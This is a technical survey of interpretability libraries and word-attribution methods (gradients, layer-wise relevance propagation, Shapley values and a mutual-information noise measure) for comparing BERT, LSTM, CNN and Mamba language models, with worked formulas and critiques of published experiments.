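TransformerLens 3.0 launched with support for 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. Its documentation later listed 53 adapters, including ones for BERT, the translation-style model T5 and the speech model HuBERT, but none for an LSTM or text CNN. The project has since added others, such as FalconMamba and the first GPT. The 9,000 models are those considered compatible, and *TransformerBridge Models* lists a separate verification status for each. For several recent adapters, the developers tested a tiny stand-in and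 listed the full-size models as unverified.

Larson called the Mamba support at launch preliminary and the implementations "rough, proof-of-concept". According to the TransformerLens README, the Mamba adapters match HuggingFace's output exactly and have 81 tests of their own. The main benchmark suite does not cover them because it is built for the structure of a Transformer. The README lists hooks for the projections and the convolution inside a Mamba block, but not for the recurrent state h. A separate function computes a matrix for Mamba-2 that users can compare with attention weights, although its rows need not sum to 1 because Mamba-2 applies no softmax to it.

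The coverage of nnterp is narrower. Dumas gives the number of architecture families as 16 in one place and 21 in another, and lists 26 model classes that passed the tests. Access to attention weights was unfinished for four of those classes. BERT is missing because nnterp supports only causal Transformers.

The TransformerLens adapter for BERT handles versions that predict masked words or judge whether one passage follows another, according to TransformerLens' *bert module*. NNsight is a safer choice for a BERT fine-tuned as a classifier, as in the 2019 comparison. *Interpreto* (2025) also works with HuggingFace classifiers and provides importance scores and learned concepts.

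LSTMs had better dedicated support in 2020 through *diagNNose* (Jumelet, 2020), which gave recurrent models and Transformers the same interface and also gave access to an LSTM's gates. Jumelet used it to test whether models choose the right verb form in sentences such as "The women near John remember", where a singular name separates a plural subject from its verb. BERT was right in 88.4% of cases, the LSTM in 68.9% and DistilRoBERTa, a small Transformer, in 32.4%. The models' hidden states were still not equivalent, because the LSTM's came from the last word before the verb and BERT's from a mask in the verb's place.

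General tools now fill most of the gap. Poupart's comparison of libraries lists NNsight, Captum and TDHook among those that accept any PyTorch model. Poupart chose the features compared to show TDHook's strengths, but NNsight's own documentation confirms that it does accept any PyTorch model. The older toolkit *NeuroX* (2018) also accepts any neural model and can rank neurons by how strongly they correlate across several models. Google's Language Interpretability Tool, which visualises a model's behaviour, isn't tied to one architecture because users write a short wrapper that declares the model's inputs and outputs.

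| Tool | BERT | LSTM and text CNN | Mamba | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 3 | Own adapter | No adapter | Experimental | Reading and changing internals under common names |
| nnterp | No | No | Not among tested models | The same, for causal Transformers |
| NNsight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reading and changing internals under each model's own names |
| TDHook | Yes | Yes | Yes | The same, with more than 25 ready-made methods |
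| Captum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Importance scores, with more than 35 methods |
| diagNNose (2020) | Yes | LSTM only | No | Probes, grammar tests and importance scores |

A tool that accepts any model may still not give access to every value inside it. PyTorch's standard LSTM module runs the whole text through all its stacked layers in one call. It returns the hidden state (h) at every word for the top layer only, plus the final hidden state and cell state (c) of each layer. A hook on a four-layer LSTM therefore does not capture the word-by-word states of the lower three layers. Researchers can get the hidden states of those layers by building the stack from four one-layer modules and copying the trained weights into them. To get the cell state at every word, they have to run the LSTM one word at a time.

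TorchLens can help with a recurrent model written that way. Taylor and Kriegeskorte (2023) designed it to save the result of every operation in an unmodified PyTorch model and to verify the saved values. It numbers repeated passes through the same part, so the label `linear_1_1:2` refers to a linear layer's second pass. Text CNNs are easier to record, since a plain hook on each convolution layer captures all the filter outputs before pooling.

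NNsight or plain hooks with a short conversion function for each model are the most practical choice for comparing all four architectures from 2019. The conversion functions put the axes in the same order and attach the labels, and the researcher has to test them on sentences short enough to check by hand.

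## Word-importance scores and the conditions for comparing them

Attribution scores measure how much an input word matters to a hidden state or to a model's output. Once software can read the models' internals, these scores are a natural way to compare the models, because they all receive the same words. Researchers compute the scores from gradients, by passing relevance backwards through the network, or by changing the input.

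### Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which one quantity changes when another changes slightly. If raising one entry of the embedding of "funny" by 0.01 raises a classifier's score for "positive" by 0.03, the gradient for that entry is 3. An embedding has hundreds of entries, so researchers need a rule for combining their gradients into one score per word. Guan and colleagues averaged the gradients' absolute values. Another common score, gradient × input, multiplies each gradient by the embedding entry and adds up the products. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients over many inputs between a neutral baseline and the real sentence, which takes many passes through the model.

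### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output score backwards from layer to layer until every input has a share. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, give the usual rule for a linear layer, which apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = xᵢWᵢⱼ

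Here Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j and zᵢⱼ is what input i contributes to that neuron. If two inputs contribute 6 and 2 to a neuron with a relevance of 4, they receive 3 and 1. The total stays at 4, a property known as conservation. The procedure can also stop at a hidden layer, as in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), which used LRP to score attention heads.

Programs often compute LRP as gradient × input with modified gradients. The version in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) matches the original rule except for a rescaling of each layer. The rescaling does not change the ranking of the input words, but it could distort a comparison of relevance between layers.

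### Perturbation and Shapley values

The simplest perturbation score is leave-one-out, the change in the output when one word is missing:

LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Suppose a classifier's output for the "positive" class is −3 on "not funny", −1 on "not" alone, 2 on "funny" alone and 0 with both words masked. Leave-one-out gives "not" a score of −3 − 2 = −5 and "funny" a score of −3 − (−1) = −2. These scores add up to −7, although the two words together changed the output by only −3.

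Shapley values, which come from game theory, remove this discrepancy by averaging a word's effect over all the sets of other words it could join. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, use the standard formula

φ(a) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S))

where n is the number of words, v(S) is the model's score when only the words in S are visible, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out a. In the example, "not" changes the score by −1 on its own and by −5 after "funny", so its Shapley value is −3. The value of "funny" is the average of 2 and −2, which is 0. The two values add up to −3, as they should. But a value of 0 hides the fact that "funny" has a strong effect whose direction depends on "not".

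Zhang and colleagues therefore also measure interaction between words. They compute the value of several words treated as one unit, then subtract the value each word would have with the others absent. For "not funny", the interaction is −3 − (−1 + 2) = −4. Because the number of word sets doubles with every added word, they estimate the values by sampling. They needed about 1,000 samples for stable results.

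### Coherency, generality and a rescaled layer

Besides coherency, Guan and colleagues require generality, meaning that a score should work with few restrictions on the architecture or task. They judged coherency separately for positions, layers and models, which made four criteria in total. In their assessment, LRP failed all four and gradients failed three.

A small network shows the problem with gradients. Its first layer multiplies an input of 2 by 3, giving a hidden state of 6, and its second layer multiplies that by 0.5, giving an output of 3. Multiplying the first layer's output by 10 and dividing the second layer's weight by 10 leaves the network's output the same for every input, but the gradient at the hidden state falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

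| Quantity | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 6 | 60 |
| Gradient of the state with respect to the input | 3 | 30 |
| Gradient of the output with respect to the state | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| That output gradient times the state | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient of the output with respect to the input | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The layer now looks ten times as important when measured by the gradient of its state and a tenth as important when measured by the gradient of the output, although the model behaves the same. In practice, this kind of rescaling happens when older versions of TransformerLens fold LayerNorm weights, which rescales each entry of the normalised vector without changing the predictions.

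Rescaling affects the other families of scores less. LRP depends on each input's share of the total, so a common factor of 10 cancels out. Leave-one-out is unaffected if it measures the change in the output. If it measures how far the hidden state moves, the score also grows tenfold unless the researcher divides by the state's typical size. Rescaling is therefore a problem for raw gradients of hidden states, which Guan and colleagues used as a baseline, but not for LRP or gradient × state.

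Gradients, relevances and leave-one-out scores all depend on the scale of a model's output, so their sizes can't be compared directly between models. Two classifiers can agree on every label while one produces output scores ten times as large, which makes its word-importance scores ten times as large too. Dividing each sentence's word-importance scores by their total puts them on a common scale, but they then show only how each model distributes importance among the words.

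Developers train all four of the 2019 architectures with gradients, which weakens Guan and colleagues' objection that gradients have limited generality because they need a differentiable model. LRP, however, needs a suitable rule for every kind of operation. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions for Transformers left out the feed-forward parts. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) reduces this obstacle by applying the rules to the graph of basic operations that software already records to compute gradients.

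### The 2019 tests

Guan and colleagues proposed a measure that estimates how much of a word a hidden state retains, and compared it with gradients, LRP and a perturbation method from image recognition. To test scores across positions, they trained a two-layer LSTM with attention to reverse sequences of the letters a, b, c and d. The model reached 81.21% accuracy, so a heat map of word scores at each step should show it working backwards through the input. Their measure showed this pattern most clearly, gradients and perturbation showed it less clearly, and LRP showed no clear pattern.

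To compare layers, they used a four-layer bidirectional LSTM trained on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Their measure fell steadily from layer to layer, the perturbation scores fell more noisily, and gradients and LRP gave no coherent pattern. This test favours an information measure, which should fall steadily because a layer cannot contain more information about the words than the layer it is computed from. Gradients measure sensitivity, which can rise or fall with depth.

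The test across models used Transformers that differed only in regularisation, a penalty on large weights. With the strongest penalty, the last hidden layer retained only the word "rare" from the example sentence. With half that penalty, it also retained "charm". Guan and colleagues concluded that the heavily penalised models kept too little information, which may explain their lower accuracy. Neither gradients nor Integrated Gradients gave comparable guidance. The published heat maps for this test do not include LRP or the perturbation method, and all the models share one architecture, so the test is weak evidence for claims about comparing a Transformer with an LSTM.

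All three verdicts are based on heat maps for a few examples. The LRP maps also show absolute values, which breaks conservation. For example, relevances of 3 and −1 add up to 2, but their absolute values add up to 4.

### Tests with a known answer

A scored test would need a model for which the correct attribution is known, a numerical measure of how far each attribution is from the correct one, and many inputs. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) argue in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* that human judgements of which words matter can't replace the known correct attribution, because a model may rely on different words than people do.

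They built such a test around a small recurrent network that decides whether one digit occurs more often than another in a sequence. Its first layer picks out the two digits and its recurrent layer counts them. The correct attribution for the states between the two layers therefore gives an equal share to every occurrence of either digit and nothing to the rest. De Cao and colleagues measured each method's distance from this attribution with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to about 0.69 for no overlap. Guan and colleagues' measure scored 0.24, only slightly better than Integrated Gradients at 0.27.

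Exact erasure, which removes as many inputs as possible without changing the prediction, also scored 0.27. If the digits being counted are 8 and 1, a single 8 is enough to produce the answer "more 8s", so erasure assigns importance to one 8 and none to the others, even though the model counted them all. De Cao and colleagues call this hindsight bias. Their own method, DiffMask, trains a small network to predict from the hidden states which inputs the model can do without, and it scored 0.00. However, they designed both the test and the winning method, and they left LRP and plain gradients out of the comparison.

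Their test covers one layer of one model, so it does not measure coherency. Rescaling can measure it with little compute, by multiplying a layer's output by 10 in a trained model, adjusting the weights applied to that output to compensate, and measuring any change in the scores, which should stay the same.

### Relevance rules for attention and Mamba

LRP has improved since 2019. It is difficult to apply to a Transformer because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the attention weights and the values. AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors. CP-LRP, an older variant, treats the attention weights as constants and gives all the relevance to the values.

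You et al. show that the scores produced by the equal split depend on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, computing (2 × 3) × 4 gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while computing 2 × (3 × 4) gives them 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each number 24 in both cases. They then trained two attention networks without softmax on images of handwritten digits. The networks shared their weights and computed the same function, but multiplied in a different order. Their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79, whereas identical scores would have a correlation of 1. A difference in LRP scores between two architectures can therefore come from how they arrange a calculation, even if they respond to words identically.

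On BERT, LRP nevertheless did much better than Integrated Gradients. You et al. fine-tuned the model on film reviews from SST and measured how well each method's scores correlated with leave-one-out scores. The correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for Integrated Gradients. They also removed words in order of relevance to measure how well each ranking separated important words from unimportant ones. On that test, AttnLRP scored 0.83, CP-LRP 0.79 and Integrated Gradients 0.12. The better LRP rule depends on the test, but these results weaken the case for dismissing LRP because of the 2019 heat maps.

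Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to Mamba in *MambaLRP*. They found that gradient × input violates conservation in three places: the activation function, the state-space part and the gate that multiplies its output. For example, at a gate that computes 2 × 3 = 6, each factor receives a relevance of 6, so the total doubles to 12. MambaLRP halves the relevance at the gate, which is equivalent to AttnLRP's equal split. In the other two places, it treats input-dependent terms as constants. On a Mamba model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on SST-2, MambaLRP scored 1.248 in a word-removal test, compared with 0.216 for Integrated Gradients and −0.106 for gradient × input.

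AttnLRP and MambaLRP make relevance approximately comparable across the layers of one model, because conservation keeps the total relevance roughly the same in every layer, although constant terms absorb some of it. Neither method puts the scores of two models on a common scale. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues therefore compared models by rank, counting gendered words among the five most relevant tokens in short biographies of surgeons and nurses. In the nurse biographies, the share of gendered words among these tokens was 0.24 for GPT-2, 0.06 for RoBERTa and 0.058 for the smallest Mamba. They conclude that Mamba depends less on gendered words than all three Transformers they considered, but the difference from RoBERTa is negligible, and the Transformer figures come from an earlier study.

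### Attention-like matrices for recurrent models

Mamba computes no attention weights, but researchers can derive similar numbers from its recurrence. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, start from

αᵢⱼ = Cᵢ (Aⱼ₊₁ · … · Aᵢ) Bⱼ

where Bⱼ controls how word j enters the state, the A terms how much of it survives until word i, and Cᵢ how the model reads it out. They then multiply in the effects of the convolution, activation and gate. The same approach covers two other recent recurrent designs, RWKV and Griffin.

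Wolf and colleagues find that the resulting matrices look similar to a Transformer's, but they scaled the two kinds differently for display. They applied softmax to each row of the Transformer's matrices. For the recurrent models, they took absolute values and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. Softmax would turn the raw numbers 2, 1 and 0 into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while the rescaling would turn them into 1, 0.5 and 0. Taking absolute values also hides the sign of negative weights, which softmax never produces. Readers can use the pictures to compare rough patterns, such as more long-distance links in deeper layers, but the values are not comparable across layers or models.

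The approach also has limits for the 2019 models. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) found that trained recurrent networks with linear updates and multiplicative gates can behave as attention layers, but trained LSTMs did not.

### Normalised relevance

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, address comparisons across layers. They assign a relevance to every path that runs from an input through one neuron per layer to the output, and require these relevances to add up to 1. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the relevances of the paths through it, so the relevances in each layer also add up to 1.

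They tested the idea on a recurrent network that reads 100 inputs, of which only number 80 determines the label. Normalised relevance scores singled out input 80, while unnormalised scores exploded at the early steps. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of normalisation, because the unnormalised version used settings (α = 1.5, β = 0) that do not conserve relevance. If each step multiplies total relevance by 1.5, it grows about 3,300-fold over twenty steps.

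The guarantee holds across the layers of a model but not across different models. A relevance of 0.3 is a share of one model's output, and it depends on the propagation rules the researcher chose for that architecture. Relevances can also be negative, so a layer with values of 1.4 and −0.4 has the same total as one with 0.7 and 0.3. Xiong and colleagues tested image classifiers and the small recurrent network, but no language model.

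### Shapley interactions in five language models

Shapley values suit comparisons across architectures better, because they require only a model's outputs. Zhang and colleagues applied them to BERT, ELMo, Kim's CNN, a two-layer LSTM and a Transformer. They built a tree for each sentence by repeatedly merging the two neighbouring words or phrases with the strongest relative interaction.

In a first test on 2,048 logical functions whose true groupings were known, the method recovered 97.8% of the groups, against 61.3% for the best rival method. A second test compared the language models' trees with grammatical parse trees, using an F1 score that reaches 100 for a perfect match. The table gives the results for SST-2 and for CoLA, where the models judge whether a sentence is acceptable English.

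| Source of the tree | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 36.1 | 17.7 |
| ELMo | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| CNN | 15.2 | 11.7 |
| LSTM | 12.7 | 29.1 |
| Transformer | 3.5 | 23.5 |
| Random tree | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Tree that always branches to the right | 60.5 | 47.4 |

BERT's interactions follow grammar more closely than the other models' on CoLA, but not on SST-2. A tree that always branches right matches the parses better than any of the models, because English phrases tend to branch that way.

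These F1 scores are comparable across models because they depend on the shape of the tree, not the size of the outputs. The Shapley values are not comparable, because Zhang and colleagues computed them from scores before softmax, whose scale varies between models. Using probabilities would give every model the same unit. Zhang and colleagues also tested only the final output. The method can be applied to a hidden layer, but the researcher must then reduce the layer's state to a single number, and choosing that number raises the problem of scale again.

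## Measuring how much of a word a hidden state retains

To meet their coherency requirement, Guan and colleagues based their score on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They chose it for its equitability, meaning that it depends on how strongly two quantities are related and not on the form of the relationship. Kinney and Atwal (2014), in *Equitability, mutual information, and the maximal information coefficient*, defined this property mathematically and proved that mutual information has it. Any reversible change to a hidden state, such as rotating or rescaling it, leaves its mutual information with the input words unchanged. However, Guan and colleagues could only estimate mutual information for a deep network, and the estimate does not have all the properties of the exact quantity.

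### From a body of text to a single word

If X is the input sentence and S the hidden state, then

MI(X; S) = H(X) − H(X|S)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X) is the uncertainty about the sentence before anyone sees the state, and H(X|S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the sentence is one of eight equally likely ones, H(X) is 3 bits. A state that narrows the choice to two sentences leaves 1 bit, so it contains 2 bits about the sentence.

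H(X) is the same for every layer, so Guan and colleagues treat it as a constant and estimate only H(X|S), the information that the state discards. H(X|S) is an average over all states. For one sentence x with state s = Φ(x), where Φ stands for all the layers up to the one under study, the discarded information is

H(X|s) = −∫ p(x′|s) log p(x′|s) dx′

Here p(x′|s) is the probability that the state came from sentence x′. If many sentences could have produced the state, the probability is spread across them and the entropy is high.

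The last step divides this amount among the words. Assuming that the words are independent, Guan and colleagues write

H(X|s) = Σᵢ H(Xᵢ|s)

and use H(Xᵢ|s) as the score for word i. They distinguish it from the attribution scores that explain a model's output. A word can remain in a hidden state without affecting the prediction, and they suggest reading their score as the confidence with which the network uses a word.

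### Estimating the loss with noise

The probabilities p(xᵢ|s) are out of reach for a deep network, so Guan and colleagues measure how much noise each word can take before the hidden state changes. They add Gaussian noise εᵢ to the embedding of word i, with the same standard deviation σᵢ in each of its K entries, and look for the values of σ that minimise

L(σ) = E‖Φ(x + ε) − s‖² − λ Σᵢ H(X̃ᵢ|s)

where X̃ᵢ is the noisy version of word i. The first term is the average squared change in the hidden state, which keeps the noise small. The second term rewards noise, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two. The entropy of Gaussian noise has an exact formula:

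H(X̃ᵢ|s) = (K/2) log(2πe) + K log σᵢ

Putting this into the loss, dropping the part that does not depend on σ and dividing by Kλ leaves a sum of −log σᵢ and the squared change. Guan and colleagues also divide the squared change by σS², the variance of the hidden state over a sample of inputs. The final loss is

L(σ) = Σᵢ (−log σᵢ) + (1/(Kλ)) · E‖Φ(x + ε) − s‖² / σS²

For "It is very funny !", the program searches for five values of σ, one for each token. In the illustration by Guan and colleagues, "funny" gets a small σ, while "It" gets a large one because its embedding can change a lot without affecting the state, so the state has discarded most of the word. The program must repeat the search for every sentence and layer.

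To replace probabilities with noise, Guan and colleagues "roughly assume" in the paper's supplement that the probability of a noisy input falls with the squared distance between its state and s. This would be right if s were a measurement with Gaussian error. A trained network's hidden state has no such error, because the same input always gives the same state.

### A case with an exact solution

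The loss can be minimised by hand if the state is a weighted sum of two words, s = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂. The noise then changes the state by a₁ε₁ + a₂ε₂, and the average squared change is K(a₁²σ₁² + a₂²σ₂²). The loss becomes

L = −log σ₁ − log σ₂ + (a₁²σ₁² + a₂²σ₂²) / (λσS²)

Setting the derivative for each σ to zero gives

σᵢ = σS · √(λ/2) / |aᵢ|

A word with twice the weight of another therefore gets half the σ. Multiplying the state by 10 multiplies both σS and the weights by 10, so σ stays the same, whereas a raw gradient would change.

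Doubling just one weight reduces its σ by less than half, because the state's variance changes too. Suppose the weights are 10 and 20, the two words vary equally, and the first weight rises to 20. The standard deviation of the state then grows by a factor of 1.26, so σ₁ falls to 63% of its old value and σ₂ rises by 26%, even though the second weight has not changed.

A tutorial notebook, Microsoft's *merge two notebooks*, tests the program on a similar state with five words and weights of 10, 20, 5, −20 and −10. After 5,000 steps, the values of σ are 0.00315, 0.00157, 0.00634, 0.00157 and 0.00313, nearly inversely proportional to the absolute values of the weights. The inputs have a standard deviation of 0.01, so the state's is about 0.32, and the formula reproduces the results with a λ of about 0.02. The search is a little noisy, and the σ of the second word ranged from 0.00157 to 0.00181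 in the three published runs of this example. Small differences between words or layers are therefore weak evidence unless they persist over repeated runs.

If the inputs are independent and Gaussian, the exact mutual information can also be calculated for this state. Per entry, the state contains 0.36 bits about a word with a weight of 20, 0.07 bits about one with a weight of 10, and 0.02 bits about one with a weight of 5. In this case, the noise method ranks the words correctly but overstates the differences between them. A σ four times as large corresponds to a loss of 2 more bits per entry, while the exact difference between the largest and smallest weights is 0.34 bits.

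### Words that depend on one another

Words in a sentence are not independent, since "It is very" makes "funny" more likely than "table". Guan and colleagues point out that attribution methods often also assume independence. But dividing H(X|s) among the words requires the stronger assumption that the words are independent once the state is known. Any state that combines words can violate this assumption, even if the words were originally independent.

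The sum of the information a hidden state loses about each word is never smaller than the true loss, and it is too large whenever the state stores a relation between words. For example, a phrase made of "very" or "not" followed by "good" or "bad", all equally likely, contains 2 bits. If a hidden state records only whether the phrase is positive, as "very good" and "not bad" are, two possible phrases remain, so the state retains 1 bit and discards 1. But a positive phrase is as likely to start with "very" as with "not", and as likely to end in "good" as in "bad", so the loss for each word is 1 bit. These losses add up to 2 bits, which would mean that the state retains nothing.

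A related weakness is that noise drawn independently for each word almost never produces changes that cancel out. If s = x₁ + x₂, for example, raising x₁ by 5 and lowering x₂ by 5 leaves the state unchanged, so the true range of inputs that fit the state includes all such pairs. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing the σ of individual words instead of adding up the losses. Even then, a large σ for both "not" and "good" would not show that the state has lost the negation.

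### If different sentences have different states

One objection to the whole approach is that trained models may not discard anything. Guan and colleagues themselves note that H(X|s) reaches its minimum when no other sentence has the same state as x. For a finite set of possible sentences, that minimum is zero. States that differ only in a distant decimal place still count as different, because exact mutual information does not depend on how hard a difference is to detect.

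Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made this argument about a different tool in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. If a model gives every sentence its own representation, the representation contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) give strong evidence in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that GPT-style Transformers meet this condition. They prove that different texts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token, both before and after training. They also ran billions of comparisons on six trained models and found no two texts that shared a state, and their algorithm recovers the exact input text from hidden states.

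The proof does not cover BERT, LSTMs or CNNs, and its conclusion fails for some text CNNs. If all the filters have width one, max-over-time pooling gives the same vector for any order of the words. For most layers of most models, though, the claim that a layer has "discarded" a word is probably not strictly true.

What σ does measure is sensitivity. When the noise is small, the solution is approximately

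σᵢ ≈ σS · √(Kλ/2) / ‖Jᵢ‖

where Jᵢ contains the gradients of all entries of the state with respect to all entries of word i's embedding, and ‖Jᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The score is then the inverse of a gradient, corrected for the spread of the state. Larger noise adds a second advantage, because it tests a whole neighbourhood of the input. These are real improvements over the gradient baseline, but they make the measure a better gradient and not a count of information.

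The programmer Frozenmad (2019), in *merge two notebooks*, applied the method to the third layer of a pre-trained BERT, using the sentence "rare bird has more than enough charm to make it memorable." The σ was 0.263 for "to" and 0.134 for "memorable". Each embedding has 768 entries, so by the entropy formula the loss is about 750 bits larger for "to" than for "memorable". But picking one of the roughly 30,000 tokens in BERT's vocabulary takes at most 15 bits. The 750 bits describe a cloud of points in embedding space, almost none of which correspond to a word.

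### Reversible changes to the state

Exact mutual information is the same for any two states that can be converted into each other. The estimate also stays the same when every entry of the state is multiplied by the same factor, but other reversible changes can alter it. Suppose one model's hidden state stores the embeddings of two words as (x₁, x₂), and another model's stores (x₁, 10x₂). Dividing the second half by 10 recovers the first state, so both states retain both words in full.

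The result depends on what σS² means. Guan and colleagues describe it only as the variance of S, which could be one average for the whole state or a separate variance for each entry. If it is an average and the embeddings have unit variance, it rises from 1 to (1 + 100)/2 = 50.5. The permitted change in the state grows with it, so σ₁ rises to 7.1 times its old value and σ₂ falls to 0.71 times its old value. The first word would seem to have faded, although the state still contains it unaltered. The table gives the exact solutions for this and two other reversible changes, with λ = 0.02.

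| State | σ₁ and σ₂ with one average variance | σ₁ and σ₂ with a variance for each entry |
|---|---|---|
| (x₁, x₂) | 0.100 and 0.100 | 0.100 and 0.100 |
| (x₁, 10x₂) | 0.711 and 0.071 | 0.100 and 0.100 |
| (x₁ + x₂, x₂) | 0.122 and 0.087 | 0.141 and 0.082 |
| (x₁, x₂, x₁, x₂) | 0.071 and 0.071 | 0.071 and 0.071 |

Separate variances fix the problem when one part of the state has grown. They do not help when the state mixes the words, as in the third row, and trained layers mix words all the time.

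In the last row, the state stores everything twice, and both values of σ fall by 29%. The published loss sums the squared change over all entries of the state but divides by K, the width of the embedding, so longer states get smaller values of σ. This matters when comparing a layer that is a single pooled vector with one that joins the states of every position, as Guan and colleagues do. Dividing by the number of entries instead of K would remove the effect.

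### Embedding units and widths

The noise is measured in the units of the embeddings, which differ between models. If all of a model's embeddings are multiplied by 10 and the weights applied to them are divided by 10, every hidden state and prediction stays the same, but σ rises tenfold. At a width of 768, this raises the estimated loss per word by about 2,550 bits. The measure therefore still depends on the scale of the input embeddings, as gradients do.

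The cause is the decision to treat H(X) as a constant. Within one model it is constant, but a model with larger embeddings has a larger H(X), and in the full formula for mutual information the two increases cancel. Putting a Gaussian version of H(X) back gives a score of

log(τ / σᵢ)

per embedding entry, where τ is the standard deviation of the model's embeddings. This number has no units. It also removes the factor K, which otherwise makes a halving of σ worth 256 bits per word in the scratch Transformer of the 2019 paper and 768 bits in BERT. Models still need the same λ, since a fourfold increase in λ doubles σ in the linear case and lowers the score by 1 bit per entry.

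Neither the paper nor the code makes this correction. The documentation for Guan and colleagues' code recommends setting the `scale` option to ten times the standard deviation of the embeddings. This option only limits how large σ can become and does not convert values between models. Without a limit, σ would keep growing during the search for a word that has no effect on the state. The values that the program returns match the formula in the linear case, which confirms that they are still in embedding units.

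The published examples do not follow the recommendation consistently either. Microsoft's linear example sets the limit using a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times that of its inputs, and Frozenmad's BERT example leaves the option at its default. It also adds the noise after the model's whole embedding layer, where the vectors already include the position code and have been normalised. In an LSTM without these steps, the noise would go directly into the word embeddings. Two models can therefore differ in σ because of where the noise enters. A fair comparison should report σ divided by the spread of the vectors that received the noise.

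### Usable information

The best defence of the measure is that exact information was never what researchers wanted to know. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a reader without the key can do nothing with it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that takes the reader's abilities into account. For a chosen family V of prediction functions, the usable information that a state S contains about a word W is

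I_V(S → W) = H_V(W) − H_V(W|S)

Here H_V(W|S) is the lowest average prediction error, in bits, that any function in V achieves when it sees the state, and H_V(W) is the lowest error without the state. If V contained every possible function, the difference H_V(W) − H_V(W|S) would be ordinary mutual information. With a limited V, later layers can contain more usable information than earlier ones, because computation can make information easier for functions in V to extract.

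The noise measure fits this idea loosely. It describes what remains for a reader who sees the hidden state with blur fixed in proportion to the state's spread. Under this interpretation, a large σ for "to" means that the differences between "to" and similar inputs have become too faint for such a reader to detect, which is meaningful even if the model is injective. The interpretation also explains why the estimate can change when a reversible step mixes the state's entries, because the blur then hides different information. But Guan and colleagues did not derive the measure this way, and the blur belongs only to the method, since the layers above receive the exact state.

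A more direct test is to train the same kind of decoder on each model to predict the input word from the hidden state. The decoder's error on new sentences is measured in bits, so it does not depend on the units or width of the embeddings. If the decoders are linear and have enough data, all four states in the table get the same score, because a linear decoder can undo the rescaling, the mixing and the duplication. However, the researcher has to choose the family of decoders and train one for every layer. The result is also usually an average over many sentences, whereas the noise method can score the words of a single sentence once σS has been estimated from a sample. The noise method is therefore still useful for exploring examples, and decoders can be used to check any general claim.

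### Which part of a word remains

The score for a word does not show what the state retains about it. A state that stores only the sentiment of "tragic" and another that stores only its part of speech could have the same σ. Guan and colleagues therefore add an analysis of word attributes. They represent an attribute such as "emotional adjective" by a set of words, including "happy", "sorrowful" and "sad", and compute

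r = log p(xᵢ|s) − average of log p(x′|s) over the words x′ in the set

When r is small, the state hardly distinguishes the actual word from other words with the same attribute, so most of what it retains about the word is the attribute.

The definition is reasonable, but the Gaussian noise leaves it with little to measure. Because the noise is centred on the word's embedding and equally wide in all directions, the formula reduces to

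r = (average of ‖x′ − xᵢ‖² over the set) / (2σᵢ²)

The numerator of r depends only on the embeddings. If the average squared distance from "tragic" is 40 for emotional adjectives and 60 for nouns, r is 50% higher for nouns in every layer. Only σ can change with depth, and it scales r for all attributes by the same factor. The analysis can therefore show that a model's embeddings group emotional words, but not that a particular layer has kept information about emotion and lost information about grammar. Noise with a separate width for each direction could show this, but would require fitting many more values.

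### From a word's state to the prediction

DeepNLPVis, the tool by Li and colleagues, instead measures the information that passes from a word's hidden state at layer ℓ to the prediction:

MI(h⁽ˡ⁾(wᵢ); s)

Here s is no longer a hidden state but a prediction score. The user picks two classes, p and q, and the tool computes s = s_p / (s_p + s_q), which is above 0.5 when the model prefers p. To estimate a word's contribution, the program adds noise to that word's hidden state, with a width chosen by Guan and colleagues' method, and calculates

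Δsᵢ = (E[φ(h⁽ˡ⁾(wᵢ) + εᵢ)] − s) / σs

where φ stands for the layers above ℓ and σs is the standard deviation of the score. The larger the change in either direction, the larger the contribution. Since the result is in units of the prediction score, models with different embedding widths no longer produce scores of different kinds.

The two measures can give different results for the same state. In a BERT whose output layer uses only the final hidden state of the opening marker, noise in the final hidden state of "funny" cannot affect the prediction. The measure in DeepNLPVis therefore gives that state a contribution of zero, even though the state may still retain a great deal about "funny". The original measure is the right one for studying what a layer represents, and the measure in DeepNLPVis is the right one for finding where the prediction comes from.

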